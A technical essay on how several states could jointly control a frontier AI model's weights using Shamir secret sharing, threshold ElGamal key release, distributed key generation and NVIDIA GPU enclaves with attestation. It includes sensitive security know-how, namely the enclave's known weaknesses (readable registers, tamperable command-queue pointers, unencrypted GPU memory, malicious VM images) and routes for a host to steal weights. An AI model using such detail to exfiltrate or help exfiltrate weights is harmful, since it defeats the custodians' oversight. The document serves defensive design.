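# Secure enclaves and multiparty computation for joint control of AI model weights

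## What joint control of model weights has to achieve

Joint control of AI model weights means that nobody can run or alter a trained model unless an agreed number of parties consent. Researchers have suggested it for projects in which several companies or states pay for a model together without fully trusting one another. Two kinds of technique might enforce it. Secure enclaves are protected regions of a computer's hardware where the machine can decrypt the weights without its operator seeing them. Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption are cryptographic methods that run the model without any party holding the weights in readable form. Engineers use both kinds mostly to protect private data. Their use for sharing control over a model is much less developed, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) still called the enclave version hypothetical in *Open Problems in Technical AI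 Governance*.

A model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers, often many billions of them. A developer trains the model by adjusting these numbers until its outputs are good enough, and the final weights hold nearly everything the developer paid for in training. They are expensive to produce but easy to copy. One trillion weights at one byte each make a one-terabyte (1 TB) file, which fits on a single disk and takes about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second network link.

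Anyone who holds a readable copy of a model's weights can run the model and alter it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that once users have downloaded the weights, they can modify the model, host it themselves and pass it on beyond its developer's view. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that such models "cannot be recalled or contained". Both works are about developers who publish weights on purpose, but a copy that a thief takes or a former partner keeps can't be recalled or contained either.

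*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that if countries come to depend on an American or Chinese model, the state that controls it could copy the sensitive data they send, withhold its best capabilities or cut them off. It proposes that mid-sized powers pool chips, researchers and data and govern the result collectively. However, the partners could become dependent in the same way on the host state, the member whose territory holds the machines, because it can send in soldiers or give orders to the staff. If the weights on those machines are readable, only a treaty protects the other members. A technical lock is of interest because it would leave a host that broke the treaty with a file it could not read.

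### The Forethought proposal

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note published on 26 January 2026 by the research organization Forethought, sets out a concrete version of the idea. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and models the project on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. The United States would have 52% of the votes and host half of the computing power. Forethought argues in its introduction to the series that other countries should have real influence over a small number of decisions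 while the United States runs the project day to day, because such a project is more feasible.

One of those few points of influence is the weights. The project would encrypt them and distribute parts to each founding member, and decryption would need the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The declared purpose is to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centers once AGI existed. (Kill switches for the data centers, in the hands of all founding members, serve the same purpose.)

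The encryption clause begins "if technically feasible". Its footnote in *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of Forethought's note, reads in full: "For example, using Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar method." This is a well-understood way to divide a secret, but it doesn't address what happens after the members reconstruct it. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects to be wrong about specifics, so the gap isn't very surprising, but anyone building the system would have to fill it.

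Members of a group that wants to divide a model into parts would first have to decide what the parts are. They could be shares of a short key that unlocks the encrypted file, in which case each member holds a few bytes and somebody eventually holds the readable model. They could be shares of the weights themselves, each as large as the model and meaningless alone, on which the members might compute without recombining them. Or they could be different layers of the model, which each member holds in readable form. These designs differ in the resources they require and in whom the members have to trust. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues likewise treat enclaves, cryptographic computation and model splitting as separate routes to what they call shared model governance.

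### Nine states and a threshold of six

In a simplified version of the project, nine member states each act as a custodian, holding one share or part. Six must agree before anyone can use the model, a threshold written "6 of 9". The model has one trillion parameters at one byte each, so its weights take up 1 TB. All the machines are in one host state.

A threshold of six states out of nine follows Forethought's two-thirds rule, so the host needs five partners. If three states refuse or lose their shares, the other six can still proceed. Any four states can block the rest, because only five remain. Among the founders Forethought lists, the five countries that share intelligence are one short of the threshold, and the four chip countries are just enough to block.

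Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, considered this kind of group, in which "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" must cooperate. He observed that giving every member a veto can paralyze the group, whereas a well-chosen threshold lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block action. He started from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, this takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, because for every group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open. Letting any six of nine states open the cabinet, but no five, would take 126 locks and 56 keys per state.

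Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine one polynomial curve of degree *k* − 1 or less. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random curve of this kind whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret, then gives each party the curve's height at a different nonzero *x*.

Take a threshold of 2 of 3, for which a straight line is enough. Let the secret be 42, and do all arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The dealer draws a random slope, say 15, so the line is *q*(*x*) = 42 + 15*x*, and the three shares are

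*q*(1) = 57, *q*(2) = 72, *q*(3) = 87.

The holders of shares 1 and 3 see a rise of 30 over two steps, so the slope is 15, and one step back from 57 gives the secret, 42. The holder of share 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. If it were 0, the slope would be 57. If it were 90, the slope would be 64, because 90 + 64 = 154, which leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 97. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits the share 57 with exactly one slope, and the dealer drew the slope at random, so all 97 are equally likely no matter how much computing power the holder has. To require 6 of 9 shares, the dealer uses a curve of degree five, with five random coefficients, and hands out nine points on it.

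Parties can also hold several shares each, which may matter here because Forethought's two rules do not quite match. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, can veto any of them. The decryption rule counts only founders and, read literally, would let six other members unlock the weights over an American objection. A scheme with twelve shares, four for the United States and one for each of the others, and a threshold of nine would prevent this, because decryption would require the United States and any five partners. The simplified example gives each state one share.

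### Sharing the file or sharing a key

Shamir's method works on any number, and a file is a long number, so the nine states could split the model itself into shares. Each share would be as big as the model, so nine shares of a 1 TB model would take up 9 TB. *Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993) recalls the basic theorem that perfect secrecy requires each share to be at least as long as the secret.

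The members can save storage by encrypting the file once with a random 256-bit key and splitting only the key into shares. Each share is then 32 bytes, and all nine total 288 bytes. The encrypted file can be stored openly, on the host's disks or anyone else's. The members lose the unconditional guarantee, because secrecy now also depends on nobody breaking the cipher. Krawczyk considered this a small loss in practice, since the shares of a theoretically perfect scheme are usually sent under ordinary encryption anyway.

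He also described a middle option, which could also be what Forethought's phrase about encrypting the weights and distributing parts means. The dealer encrypts the file, cuts the encrypted file into nine fragments, any six of which are enough to rebuild it, and shares the key by Shamir's method. Each fragment is a sixth of the file, about 167 GB, and the total is 1.5 TB. No member, including the host, stores the whole encrypted model. In terms of consent, this is still a key-sharing design, because six members end up with a key and the file it opens.

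A custodian might also submit a false share to spoil the result. Krawczyk's paper includes a version that still works if enough custodians are honest. When decryption requires 6 of 9 shares, it tolerates up to three false ones. A fourth would prevent decryption, but four custodians could already do that by withholding their shares.

### Controlling decryption and controlling use

A shared key controls only the decryption of the weights. Until the weights are decrypted, even five states with a supercomputer can do nothing with the encrypted file. Decryption creates a readable copy, and anyone who can reach that copy no longer needs the key.

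Secret sharing does not protect a secret once it has been rebuilt. In Shamir's own illustration, company executives feed their cards into a device that rebuilds the company's signing key, signs a check and then destroys the key. The arrangement is safe only if the device does destroy the key. Signing a check takes an instant, but a model in service needs its weights in memory for weeks or months, on machines that the host state controls. Suppose six states agree to unlock a model for a six-month trial, and the host copies the 1 TB of weights out of memory on the first night. If the other states decline to renew the trial, the host's copy will still work. Shamir's scheme lets the dealer issue new shares of the same secret, which makes stolen old shares useless, but this does not protect weights that somebody has already read.

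So a key-sharing scheme needs a second mechanism, and there are broadly two candidates. Either hardware confines the readable weights, as an enclave should, or the custodians compute on shares or encrypted numbers, so the readable weights never exist. Splitting the layers among custodians is related to the second approach but weaker, because every part is readable and the protection depends on how hard it is to reconstruct the missing parts.

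The same difficulty arises when the model is trained, because the weights are produced on somebody's machines and somebody has to encrypt them. If the host trains the model on ordinary hardware and encrypts it afterwards, the other eight have only its word that no unencrypted copy remains. Protecting the weights from the host therefore has to start before training ends.

A lock of this kind also gives members only a veto. Eight states can prevent the host from running the model, but they cannot make the host run it for them, and the host can always switch off the power. To keep access, they need their own copies of the encrypted file and enough machines elsewhere to use it. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to deliver "guaranteed AI access", which no threshold scheme can provide by itself.

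### Which acts need consent

Joint control should distinguish between four acts. Loading puts the readable weights into the machines' memory. Inference runs the loaded model on an input. Further training changes the weights, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues note that a small amount of data is often enough to adapt a model for malicious use. Export moves a copy off the controlled machines, after which withholding consent to the other acts no longer prevents them.

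How often the members must consent is a political choice with large technical consequences. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) considered the strictest standard in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*. They asked whether each party could be required to consent to every forward pass through the model (inference) and every backward pass (the training step that corrects the weights). Forethought asks for much less. It counts deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the values to which developers align it as major decisions, but not the daily running of a deployed model.

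The looser rule is easier to negotiate, but enforcing it requires controls that distinguish between uses of the weights. They should let the host answer a million questions a day with the approved model but prevent it from retraining the model or copying it out. A decryption key alone can't do this, because the same readable weights can be used for inference, retraining and export. The controls also have to govern what the machines do with the weights after loading them.

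### The adversaries

The host state is the adversary Forethought had in mind, and it is probably the hardest to stop. It has physical control of the machines, as much time as it likes, and legal power over the people who run them.

A scheme that relies on enclaves depends on the chip maker, because a flaw in the chip's design, accidental or deliberate, could expose whatever the enclave protects. If the chip maker is subject to the host's laws, the other members would be prudent to treat it and the host as a single party.

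Insiders are the staff of the project, or of the company that develops the model under contract. Private developers also worry about insiders. The Abu Dhabi firm G42 prescribes encryption and "multi-party access controls" at the third of its four risk levels, according to a table of company safety frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Outside thieves include the intelligence services of non-member states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to keep such services from stealing weights. An intergovernmental project would have that help, but it would also have more places to break into, which Forethought lists among the drawbacks of going international. Key shares reduce this risk because a thief must obtain six of them before the members next replace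 them.

The scheme should fully withstand collusion by five or fewer members, even if one of them is the host. By design, it does not protect against six, because six governments can recover the key by pooling their shares, whether they do so in secret or after a recorded vote.

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of dishonest party. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it sees, like a host that runs the agreed software and logs all the traffic. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, for example by sending false shares, changing the software or stopping halfway. Protocols that withstand only semi-honest parties are usually simpler and faster, and they may be good enough among allies who trust each other to follow the protocol but not to refrain from snooping. A proof that assumes semi-honest behavior gives no guarantee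 against a malicious host, such as one that seizes the data center and replaces the software.

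## How a GPU enclave hides weights from the machine's operator

An enclave has to hide the weights even from an operator who has the administrator's password and can open the case. Only approved software should be able to read the weights, and only inside two chip packages. One holds the central processor (CPU), which runs the operating system and manages the work, and the other holds the graphics processor (GPU), which does nearly all the arithmetic. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU enclave with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 chip, and has kept the feature in the next two generations, Blackwell and Rubin.

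In the nine-state example, the host has to load 1 TB of weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of a Blackwell B200 as 183 GB, so a server with eight of them has 1,464 GB and can hold the whole model. A server with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB, which is too little.

### From the disk to the processor

To use the encrypted file, the host's staff start a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer inside a real one. A program called the hypervisor controls it, and whoever controls the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV-SNP) are processor features that prevent this. The processor keeps a separate temporary key for each confidential virtual machine, and neither the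 host nor the custodians ever have it. An encryption engine on the chip uses the key to encrypt whatever the virtual machine writes to the memory chips and to decrypt it when the virtual machine reads it back.

NVIDIA's GPU protection can't work without this layer, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Their paper, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, is the most detailed outside examination of the system used here.

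After the custodians release the file's key to the virtual machine, software inside it reads the encrypted file from disk and decrypts it. This is the first place where the weights are readable. A spy who taps the memory chips gets only encrypted data, but a program with enough privileges inside the virtual machine can read the weights. Memory encryption doesn't protect them if that program is malicious or has a security hole.

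### Starting the GPU in a known state

Normally the host can read and change a GPU's control registers and memory through PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its GPUs. The confidential mode blocks most of this access. But the host turns the mode on, by changing a setting stored on the GPU board and resetting the GPU. The host could instead leave the mode off, or try to load doctored firmware (the low-level software that runs on the GPU).

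Secure boot protects the GPU against doctored firmware by checking NVIDIA's signature on each piece. Nothing needs to be encrypted at this stage, because the weights have not yet arrived. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the H100's boot order partly from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. A small processor called the Foundation Security Processor starts first, after code fixed in the chip has checked its firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks that firmware too. The Foundation Security Processor then verifies the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU and starts a third processor, the Secure Processor. The driver passes the management firmware to the GPU through unprotected memory, so the host could swap the files, but it can't forge NVIDIA's signature on them.

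The GPU also sets aside most of its memory as a protected region. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the IBM and Ohio State study, gives 90% as an example. A firewall blocks the host from this region and from most of the control registers. Servers have a remote management controller, which lets technicians log in to the hardware even when the main processor is idle. The GPU restricts that controller to basic health data and disables the port that engineers use to debug chips, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

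### Across the link between processor and GPU

The virtual machine and the GPU now need keys that the host doesn't know, although every message between them passes through the host's hardware. NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU System Processor establish these keys with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties send each other public values and both compute the same secret, but an eavesdropper who sees only the public values cannot compute it. The exchange follows an industry standard called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which also lets the driver authenticate the GPU.

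The H100 and the driver derive 44 session keys from this one secret. Thirty-two protect the copy engines, which move large blocks of data in and out of GPU memory. The GPU System Processor and the Secure Processor have six each. No human needs to see the keys, and they disappear when someone resets the GPU or shuts down the virtual machine.

The weights then cross in four steps:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts a block of weights with a session key.
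2. It places the encrypted block in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory that the host can read.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the block over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the block, decrypts it and writes it into the protected region.

The link is encrypted using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. Each message carries a tag that stops matching if anyone changes the message. Both ends also keep a counter that is used in the encryption, so if the host records a valid message and resends it later, it will get an error. The host can record everything that crosses the link, but it should not be able to decrypt the recording without the session keys.

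Blackwell GPUs are also meant to support encryption in the PCIe hardware itself, which would let the GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly, without bounce buffers. Nertney and Mandakolathur list this as an option for compatible processors but elsewhere describe it as a future alternative. Gu and colleagues found in the release notes for a later NVIDIA driver that both Hopper and Blackwell still used bounce buffers. They date the Linux kernel's first support for PCIe encryption to February 2026.

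### Commands

Once the weights are in the GPU, the CPU sends it commands to run parts of the model on particular inputs. These commands also need protection, because a host that could forge them might order the GPU to copy the weights out. Asad and Grunseid describe an encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor that all work must pass through. For some setup commands, NVIDIA uses a signature without encryption, so the host can read them but cannot change them without detection. Both the encryption and the signatures use session keys.

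As a second barrier, the hardware stops a compute engine that has touched the protected region from accessing memory outside it. Only engines that encrypt outgoing data may copy it from the region to ordinary memory. If an attacker tricked the GPU into copying the weights to the host's memory, the copy should therefore be encrypted under a session key that only the GPU and the virtual machine hold.

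### Between GPUs

Eight GPUs that share a model exchange data constantly over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. When the model answers queries, the GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results, since each keeps its own portion of the weights. During training, they can also exchange weights and corrections to them, depending on how engineers divide the work.

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, encrypts data between the processor and the GPUs but leaves data on NVLink unencrypted, which Gu and colleagues attribute to performance. When NVIDIA announced the mode, it extended attestation to the switches that join the GPUs, so a verifier can check how they are configured. Somebody could still tap the connection, and a host willing to do that would be a real concern, particularly for training.

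Blackwell encrypts NVLink. According to an answer to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, the link has its own cryptographic hardware and so loses little speed. To encrypt the link, the GPUs at its two ends need to share keys, again without the host. Encrypted NVLink makes Blackwell a considerably better choice than Hopper for a jointly owned model that is too large for one GPU.

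### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt their high-bandwidth memory. Gu and colleagues found in 2025 that the H100 relies "solely on access control mechanisms" to protect it. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt the CPU's memory because its memory chips are separate parts on the circuit board, where an attacker can insert a probe. The GPU's memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip, so an attacker would have to cut open the package to probe it. The researchers consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and the designers therefore left the attack out of scope.

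The sources conflict on whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory, but its memory is probably as readable as Hopper's. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted "in GPU memory". But they measured speed and say they did not audit security, and the encrypted boundaries they list are PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which sounds like memory encryption. However, they also apply the phrase to Hopper, where it can't be literally true, so they probably mean the keys for traffic in and out. They claim protection against physical probes for PCIe and the processor's memory.

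Rubin extends the enclave from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA pairs the new GPU with Vera, a processor that supports confidential computing, unlike its predecessor, Grace. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the system encrypts data traveling between GPUs and processors. Neither the larger enclave nor the encrypted links imply that the GPU's memory is encrypted, so the custodians should assume that it is not unless NVIDIA states otherwise.

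The weights pass through the processor in minutes or hours but remain readable in GPU memory for as long as the model is in service. During that time, the package around the chip and the rules on who may read the memory protect the weights. When the session ends, the Secure Processor is supposed to wipe the memory before the host regains access to it.

### What attestation proves

Each GPU carries a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software never has access to this key. The GPU uses it to certify a second key, which it derives from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the measured data change. The GPU uses the second key to sign a report of 64 such measurements, covering firmware and security settings. A verifier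 follows a chain of certificates from the report back to NVIDIA's root certificate, asks an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each release. The processor produces a separate report on the virtual machine and the software it started with, and the certificates for that report lead back to Intel or AMD. The custodians need both reports because a genuine GPU does not protect the weights if the virtual machine using it runs the wrong program.

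Attestation lets a custodian on another continent confirm that the chips are genuine, that the confidential mode is on, and that the firmware and starting software match approved versions. It doesn't show whether those versions contain undiscovered flaws, so somebody has to have read the code. It also doesn't show whether somebody has attached a probe to the board. Attestation is typically a one-time check at startup, so it won't detect an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine a week later. The custodians can run the verifier themselves, but the root certificate, reference values and revocation list for the GPU all come from NVIDIA.

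### What outsiders could check

Gu and colleagues had no access to NVIDIA's internal specifications, so they added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls to the encryption library, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their test machine had two AMD processors and eight H100s, so their experiments do not cover Blackwell. They also do not cover NVLink, because only one GPU at a time could be used in confidential mode.

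Researchers tested the firewall by acting as a hostile host and reading the whole register space of an H100, about four million fields. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but another 1,042 still returned other values. The researchers don't know what most of these 1,042 fields do, because NVIDIA does not document them, and have asked the company to explain why the fields need to stay visible.

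They also identified six paths by which data move between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found small leaks on most of them. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of management commands but leaves the metadata of their queue readable. A host can find the queue, watch when commands pass, and alter the pointers that mark the next command, which might cause the GPU to repeat or skip one. On another path, large transfers take longer than small ones, so timing reveals something about their size. Completion signals from the Secure Processor are unprotected because that processor can decrypt but not encrypt; the researchers could not determine why. None of these leaks exposed weights, but they reveal something about what the machine is doing and in a few cases let the host interfere with it. The researchers reported all the leaks to NVIDIA.

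The weights take the sixth path. Programs load weights and launch computations through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. The researchers saw CUDA fetch the expected session keys but could only speculate about how it uses them. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 calls to the decryption routine while 8.25 GiB of data moved from GPU to processor. Those calls handled 8.44 GiB in total, so bulk data on that path does travel encrypted, at least in that direction. Showing that nothing sensitive ever bypasses the encryption would require access to the code.

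Much of the GPU's internal design is also opaque. For example, an NVIDIA talk assigns attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while the patents assign it to the Secure Processor. Gu and colleagues note that this discrepancy doesn't affect security, since both processors are in the trusted part of the chip. But a custodian that can't find out which component signs the evidence doesn't know enough to verify the design.

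### What has to work

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a commercial arrangement in which a model provider runs its model on a customer's machines. The protection is meant to hold against anyone with privileged access to the host, its storage or its network. NVIDIA excludes side channels (clues such as timing or power use), physical attack, vulnerable code inside the virtual machine, a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, and a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider. The operator can also switch the machine off. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks and count "basic" ones, such as probes on PCIe, as within scope.

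Two of these exclusions are more serious for the nine states than for an ordinary customer. The host state possesses the machines, so physical attack is one of the first things it would consider. In NVIDIA's arrangement, the model provider has no reason to supply a malicious image, because the weights are its own, but in a joint project somebody has to build the image for all nine members. If the host builds it, the host could include a program that sends the weights out, and attestation would confirm that this program was running. For high-assurance deployments, NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits and reproducible builds (which let others confirm that a program comes from the published code). Custodians would need similar checks before they approved any measurement.

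For the weights to stay hidden from the host, all of the following have to work:

| Component | What it has to do | Who supplies or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor hardware and firmware | Keep the hypervisor out of the virtual machine, encrypt its memory and report truthfully on its software | Intel or AMD |
| GPU hardware | Enforce the firewall and memory rules, encrypt outgoing data and wipe memory after use | NVIDIA |
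| GPU firmware and the key that signs it | Start only approved code and contain no exploitable flaw | NVIDIA |
| Driver and CUDA | Encrypt everything sensitive that crosses to the GPU | NVIDIA, partly as closed source |
| Virtual machine image and inference code | Use the weights only as agreed, without leaking or logging them | Whoever builds the image, subject to the members' review |
| Device keys, certificates and reference values | Identify genuine chips and approved versions, and flag revoked ones | NVIDIA, and Intel or AMD |
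| Verifier and key-release service | Reject bad evidence and release the key only when the policy allows | The custodians, or an operator they appoint |
| Chip packages and surroundings | Prevent physical probing and limit side channels | Chip makers for the packages, the host state for the building |

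## Releasing a shared key only to an attested enclave

An enclave can confine readable weights, but if the host alone decides when the enclave receives the key to them, the other members gain little. Under threshold key release, each custodian keeps a share of the key at home and contributes it only to an enclave whose attestation it has checked itself. The host can then use the model only if six states agree and its machine runs the program they agreed to.

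### The protocol for nine states

The steps below combine existing designs. The closest is *QuorumOS*, an open-source operating system for enclaves made by Turnkey, a company that secures the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a similar exchange for model weights, with one key service instead of nine custodians.

1. Each member reviews the source code of the program that will run the model, builds it and computes its measurements. The members write a manifest that lists the measurements, the program's settings and the public half of a wrapping key. At least six of them sign it.
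2. A random data key encrypts the 1 TB weights file, and the wrapping key encrypts ("wraps") the data key. Each custodian holds one share of the wrapping key's private half, with a threshold of 6 of 9. The host stores the encrypted file and the wrapped data key.
3. The host starts a confidential virtual machine and puts its GPUs in confidential mode. The program inside generates a fresh key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory.
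4. Each custodian sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation that covers these numbers, the public half of the fresh key pair and a hash of the manifest.
5. Each custodian checks the signatures of the processor and the GPUs and compares the measurements with the manifest. It also confirms that the firmware is recent, that debugging is off and that the attestation includes its own random number.
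6. A satisfied custodian encrypts its contribution to the attested public key and sends it.
7. Once it has six contributions, the enclave combines them, recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPUs.
8. The enclave erases the contributions and any keys it no longer needs.

The contributions travel through the host's network. The host can delay or drop them, but it can't read them without the enclave's private key. It also can't substitute its own public key, because the attestation covers the genuine one. The messages are small, so a custodian can take part without handling the 1 TB file.

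Each custodian can check the enclave itself instead of relying on another custodian's check. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) applies the same principle to two parties, the owner of a small add-on to a model and a client with private inputs. Each party verifies the enclave separately and withholds its secret if the check fails.

### Sending shares or partial decryptions

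In the simpler variant, each custodian sends its share to the enclave, which rebuilds the wrapping key by Shamir's method. QuorumOS works this way. Its custodians store their shares encrypted under personal keys, and after checking the attestation they re-encrypt the shares to the enclave's temporary key.

The drawback is that the enclave then holds the wrapping key itself, which opens every file wrapped under it. If the host broke into one such enclave once, it could decrypt past checkpoints and any future models wrapped under that key without anyone else's approval.

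Threshold ElGamal encryption lets the custodians keep their shares and send partial decryptions, each of which is useful for only one file. *Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography* (2026) describes the general principle that each party computes only a share of the result, and enough valid shares together give the full result.

The scheme uses a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply *G* by a number, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the number from the product. The private wrapping key is a number *x*, and the public key is *H* = *xG*. Custodian *i* holds *x*ᵢ, a Shamir share of *x*.

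To wrap a data key, a program picks a random point *M*, uses a hash of *M* as the data key, picks a random number *r* and stores two points:

*C*₁ = *rG* and *C*₂ = *M* + *rH*.

The term *rH* masks *M*. Each custodian receives *C*₁ and computes its partial decryption,

*D*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*C*₁.

The enclave adds six of these, each with a weighting λᵢ:

λ₁*D*₁ + λ₂*D*₂ + … + λ₆*D*₆ = *xC*₁ = *rH*, and so *M* = *C*₂ − *rH*.

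The contributors are custodians 1 to 6. For custodian *i*, λᵢ is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over the other five contributors *j*, with all arithmetic modulo the size of the group of points. Shamir's method uses the same coefficients to rebuild a secret. Here they multiply the points *D*ᵢ, so the sum is *rH* and *x* never appears.

This example reuses the secret 42 and the shares 57, 72 and 87 from the 2-of-3 example in the account of Shamir's method, with ordinary numbers modulo 97 in place of curve points. If *G* = 5, then *H* = 42 × 5 = 210, which leaves a remainder of 16 modulo 97. To wrap *M* = 30 with *r* = 8, the program stores *C*₁ = 8 × 5 = 40 and *C*₂ = 30 + 8 × 16 = 158, which leaves 61. Holder 1 computes 57 × 40, which leaves 49, and holder 3 computes 87 × 40, which leaves 85. Their weightings are 3/2 and −1/2, so the mask is (3 × 49 − 85)/2 = 31, and 61 − 31 = 30 recovers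 *M*. With numbers this simple, anyone could find the secret 42 by dividing *H* by *G*, and the real scheme uses a curve to prevent that.

Custodians still have to encrypt their partial decryptions to the enclave, because anyone who collected six of them could remove the mask. They should also answer only for values of *C*₁ on a signed list of approved files. Otherwise the host could present an old file's *C*₁ as a new one, or disguise it by adding a known multiple of *G*. Each custodian can attach a proof that it used its true share, so the enclave can reject false contributions.

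A break-in still exposes the weights the enclave has loaded, whichever variant the members use. Partial decryption limits the exposure to those weights and requires fresh consent for each file. Each custodian does little more than one multiplication per file, so partial decryption is probably the better choice for a joint project.

### A key that nobody has known

If one of the nine states were the dealer in Shamir's scheme, it could keep a copy of the wrapping key and ignore the threshold.

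Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each of the nine states draws its own random curve of degree five and privately sends every state, including itself, the curve's height at the recipient's position. Each state then adds up the nine heights it holds, which gives the height of the sum of all nine curves at its own position. The private key *x* is the height of that summed curve at zero. Nobody has computed *x*, and five states together can't. Each state also publishes *G* multiplied by its own curve's height at zero, and these nine points add up to the public key *H*. The states publish their curves' other coefficients multiplied by *G* too, so a recipient can detect a height that doesn't fit the sender's curve.

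*MPC terminology*, a glossary from the payments company Ripple, defines such a key ceremony as one in which the full private key is never constructed or stored in a single place. QuorumOS instead includes software for creating the key in an enclave. This is simpler, but a flaw in the enclave when the key is created could compromise everything the key later protects.

The enclave should generate the data key and wrap it before anything leaves protected memory, so that the host never sees the unwrapped key.

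### Sealing checkpoints during training

During training, the machines regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and other working data that let them resume after a failure. An unencrypted checkpoint on an ordinary disk could give the host a nearly finished model, so the training program has to encrypt each one before writing it.

ElGamal suits this task because wrapping a key requires only *H*, which is public. At each checkpoint the program draws a new data key, encrypts the checkpoint with it, wraps the key, and writes the encrypted checkpoint and wrapped key to the host's disks. The program can do this without any custodians, but reading the checkpoint back requires six of them. The final checkpoint is the trained model, so if the whole run takes place in enclaves, the weights never exist in readable form outside them.

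The custodians must approve the training program before it starts. The attestation must also cover the value of *H*. Otherwise the host could insert its own public key, then decrypt every checkpoint with the matching private key.

Some enclave hardware can derive a storage key tied to one chip, but such a key is a poor choice here because losing the chip would mean losing the checkpoint. *Dstack* (2025) describes an open-source enclave framework in which a separate service generates keys so that encrypted data can move between machines. Portability would also let members outside the host state use their own copies of a checkpoint, if they had suitable machines and six custodians agreed.

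A large training run stops often, and officials from six states can't step in every time a server fails. In QuorumOS, an enclave that already has the key can check a new enclave's attestation and manifest, then forward the key to it. A training program could do the same with a data key after most failures, and the custodians would have to act again only if every enclave that held the key had stopped. But forwarding also lets a program create more copies without the custodians' approval, so the manifest should limit how many machines may receive the key.

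Encryption doesn't show whether a checkpoint is the latest one. The host could restart from a version from before the developers' safety training, and the file would decrypt normally. *PASS* (2026) reports that dstack's operating system detects such rollbacks with counters that only go up. In the partial-decryption variant, the custodians can also refuse to release any checkpoint except the one they agreed on.

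After training, the project may need a different version of the model for everyday use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a procedure for producing one. An enclave decrypts the developer's model, quantizes it (stores its numbers with less precision), and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. It then returns the smaller model in encrypted form and shuts down. The paper's procedure involves one developer with one key. A joint project could instead wrap the result under *H* and give the signed hashes to all nine states.

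### What the custodians approve

After the custodians release the key, the enclave needs nothing more from them, and their only control is through the rules in the program they approved. A vote to "deploy the model" therefore has to become precise rules about the four acts that may need consent.

The program should load only a file with an approved hash. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that can run many models without frequent changes, but approving such a loader doesn't by itself approve a model. The rules for inference can specify who may send queries, how many they may send, and whether the enclave keeps a log. The approved program can leave out the code for further training. The rules on export are the most important, because a single permitted way to move the weights out of the enclave defeats all the other rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that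 the program do nothing with decrypted weights beyond what inference needs.

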